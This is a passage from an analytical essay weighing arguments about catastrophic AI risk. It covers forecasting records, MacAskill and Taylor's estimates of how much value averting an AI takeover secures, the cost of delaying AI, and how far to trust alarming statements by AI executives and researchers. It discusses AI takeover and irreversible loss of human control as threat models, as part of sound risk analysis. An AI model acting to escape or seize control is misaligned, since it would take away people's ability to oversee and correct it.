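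The record is less informative about catastrophe. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or national income by now, and Todd agrees that none have appeared. A rapid rise in scores on a mathematics test doesn't show that AI will escape human control. The record also doesn't show whose estimates of the danger to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, although their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 differed sixfold.

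Faster progress should still raise the estimated danger somewhat, as the 2026 panel's answers show. Suppose someone gives the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance and the slow one 80 per cent, ignoring everything in between. The risk of catastrophe by 2100 is then:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If they give the rapid scenario a 60 per cent chance because of the recent record on pace, the risk rises to 6.8 per cent, nearly double the earlier estimate.

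Faster progress in AI is very little evidence that 10<sup>24</sup> people will live. At most, it raises the chance that someone could build the technology to settle other stars or run minds as software. Whether our descendants would use that technology to create vast populations, and whether they would remain safe for millions of years, are separate questions, and nobody's forecasts about them have been tested yet.

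### MacAskill's later view

MacAskill is a useful case because he once made one of the strongest arguments against believing that we live at the most influential time. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally comparing two ways of predicting the future. One is to expect broad trends to continue and distrust any claim that the present is special, as he did in his base-rate argument. The other is to examine the causes of a particular change and accept what they imply, even if it is strange.

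He thought the second approach had predicted better, and cited the early spread of Covid-19, the arrival of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He wished he had kept a formal record. Without one, he may have remembered the successes of people he knew more easily than their failures. He also acknowledged that superforecasters did not share his new views, but Todd's scoring a year later has weakened that objection about the pace of AI.

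MacAskill gave another reason that doesn't depend on anyone's record. AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, and investment in it can't keep rising at the present rate once it takes up a large share of all spending. The next five to ten years should therefore bring unusually fast progress towards human-level AI. This resembles his older point that economic growth must eventually slow, but it concerns one decade instead of thousands of years.

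MacAskill's work has changed accordingly. After leaving Oxford he joined the research group Forethought, whose *William MacAskill* page lists articles from 2025 and 2026 on the character of AI systems, international AI projects and how to make the future better as well as longer. In 2020 he asked whether donors should save their money for later centuries, and by January 2026 he was asking which of the next two decades they should prepare for.

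Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. They argue that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on two things, how much one can reduce the risk and how good the future would be without a takeover. To estimate the second, they multiply the chances that:

- fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything
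- no other catastrophe ruins the future
- enough people with good values have power
- those people avoid serious mistakes in working out what to value and in bargaining with others

Each probability assumes that no takeover has occurred and that the conditions above it hold. For the middle date, MacAskill's figures give 0.865 × 0.97 × 0.195 × 0.416 = 0.068.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
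|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.16 | 0.042 |

The note gives the two figures for 2045 as 0.14 and 0.043, but the probabilities behind them multiply to 0.16 and 0.042. The order of the dates is the same either way.

These estimates bear on the claim that averting a catastrophe would secure the future. MacAskill and Taylor treat nearly all the value as lying in futures close to the best possible, so preventing a takeover secures only the stated fraction of it. MacAskill's figure for 2035 reduces the equivalent of 10<sup>19</sup> expected lives to about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup>, and the reductions across the table range from 4-fold to 24-fold. Both men care greatly about the long-term future, yet they discount it substantially, and the discount would be the same for a future of 10<sup>14</sup> people.

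Taylor and MacAskill also compare how much particular people can achieve. Someone choosing between the two earlier dates should prepare for 2027 if they could reduce the takeover risk by at least 29 per cent more in that case, on Taylor's figures, or 54 per cent more on MacAskill's. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet this condition. Donors may not, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time.

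They describe the calculation as rough and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. They have a more concrete reason for expecting influence, which is that many people in AI safety work at or with the leading companies, so their ideas are more likely to be used than they would be in a crowded field or a government project. Such evidence about one's own position can overcome a low prior for influence, though a job at an AI company doesn't prove that one's work there makes AI safer.

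MacAskill attended seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and expected its ideas to have little impact. He now thinks they have been enormously influential. A few people changed what the world talks about, but nobody has measured whether they changed the probability of a catastrophe.

### Promised benefits and the cost of delay

Enormous numbers also appear in arguments for building AI quickly. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, delaying it by a year could mean nearly 60 million more people die. This argument depends on claims like those behind the warnings about AI: that AI could bring the benefit, that the benefit would be as large as stated, and that a particular policy would change when the benefit arrived.

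Suppose someone accepts the promise completely and counts only people now alive. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than:

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75%

A listener who divides the danger by a hundred because it sounds too large, but does not discount the promise, would accept the delay only if its supporters claimed that it cut the risk by at least 75 percentage points. Dividing both by a hundred returns the threshold to 0.75 points. If the promise has only a 1 in 10 chance of coming true and the danger needs no discount, the threshold drops to 0.075 points.

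Counting future people lowers the threshold much further. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, each year of delay puts about one galaxy in 6.3 billion out of reach. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies settled, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk of losing that future by more than one part in 6.3 billion. The size of the future cancels out, as it did in the comparison of asteroid tracking with aid. People who count the trillions of lives that might be lost through delay therefore also have to count the trillions that would be lost in a catastrophe.

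Delay also has drawbacks that don't depend on large numbers. MacAskill and Taylor think that if powerful AI arrives later, authoritarian governments will probably control more of the future, and the world will spend more years exposed to war and engineered diseases before it arrives. But they also expect a later arrival to bring slower change and better preparation. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he favours slowing the rapid burst of progress that AI might set off, which is different from postponing its start. A fair discount would apply to the evidence for each of these effects, not just to whichever conclusion the listener dislikes.

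### What claimants stand to gain

Company leaders have made some of the most alarming statements about AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei as putting the chance that things go catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The paper proposes halting the race to build superintelligence, so its writers had reason to collect the starkest remarks they could find.

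A warning from an AI company's leader that its product could end the world may serve as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful. It can also frighten customers and invite regulation, so it isn't obvious whether the company benefits. The warning's strength as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the leader would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. If the ratio is 2, the warning raises a 5 per cent probability of danger to about 9.5 per cent. If the leader would be equally likely to give it in either case, the probability should stay at 5 per cent.

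People who give something up to speak out are harder to dismiss. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he publicly warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon also said that executives tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible. If so, their public statements already understate what they believe, and discounting those statements for hype would be a mistake.

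Other researchers also voiced concern that week. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called the figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Their sincerity is good evidence that the fear is widespread, but they may share mistaken assumptions, so their agreement counts for less than the same number of independent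 judgements.

Shared backgrounds make that a real possibility. In the 2022 tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has increasingly focused on AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that the movement's concern with speculative futures distracts people from discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to workers. People who dismiss the danger can have interests too, since companies and investors would gain from weaker regulation.

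As with the mugger, a speaker's interests matter most when nobody can check the claim. A fundraiser can raise an estimate of the future population from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> by assuming that our descendants settle more stars, and a company can promise to end disease without naming a date. Either would find it harder to invent test results for an existing AI system, because rival researchers can repeat the test.
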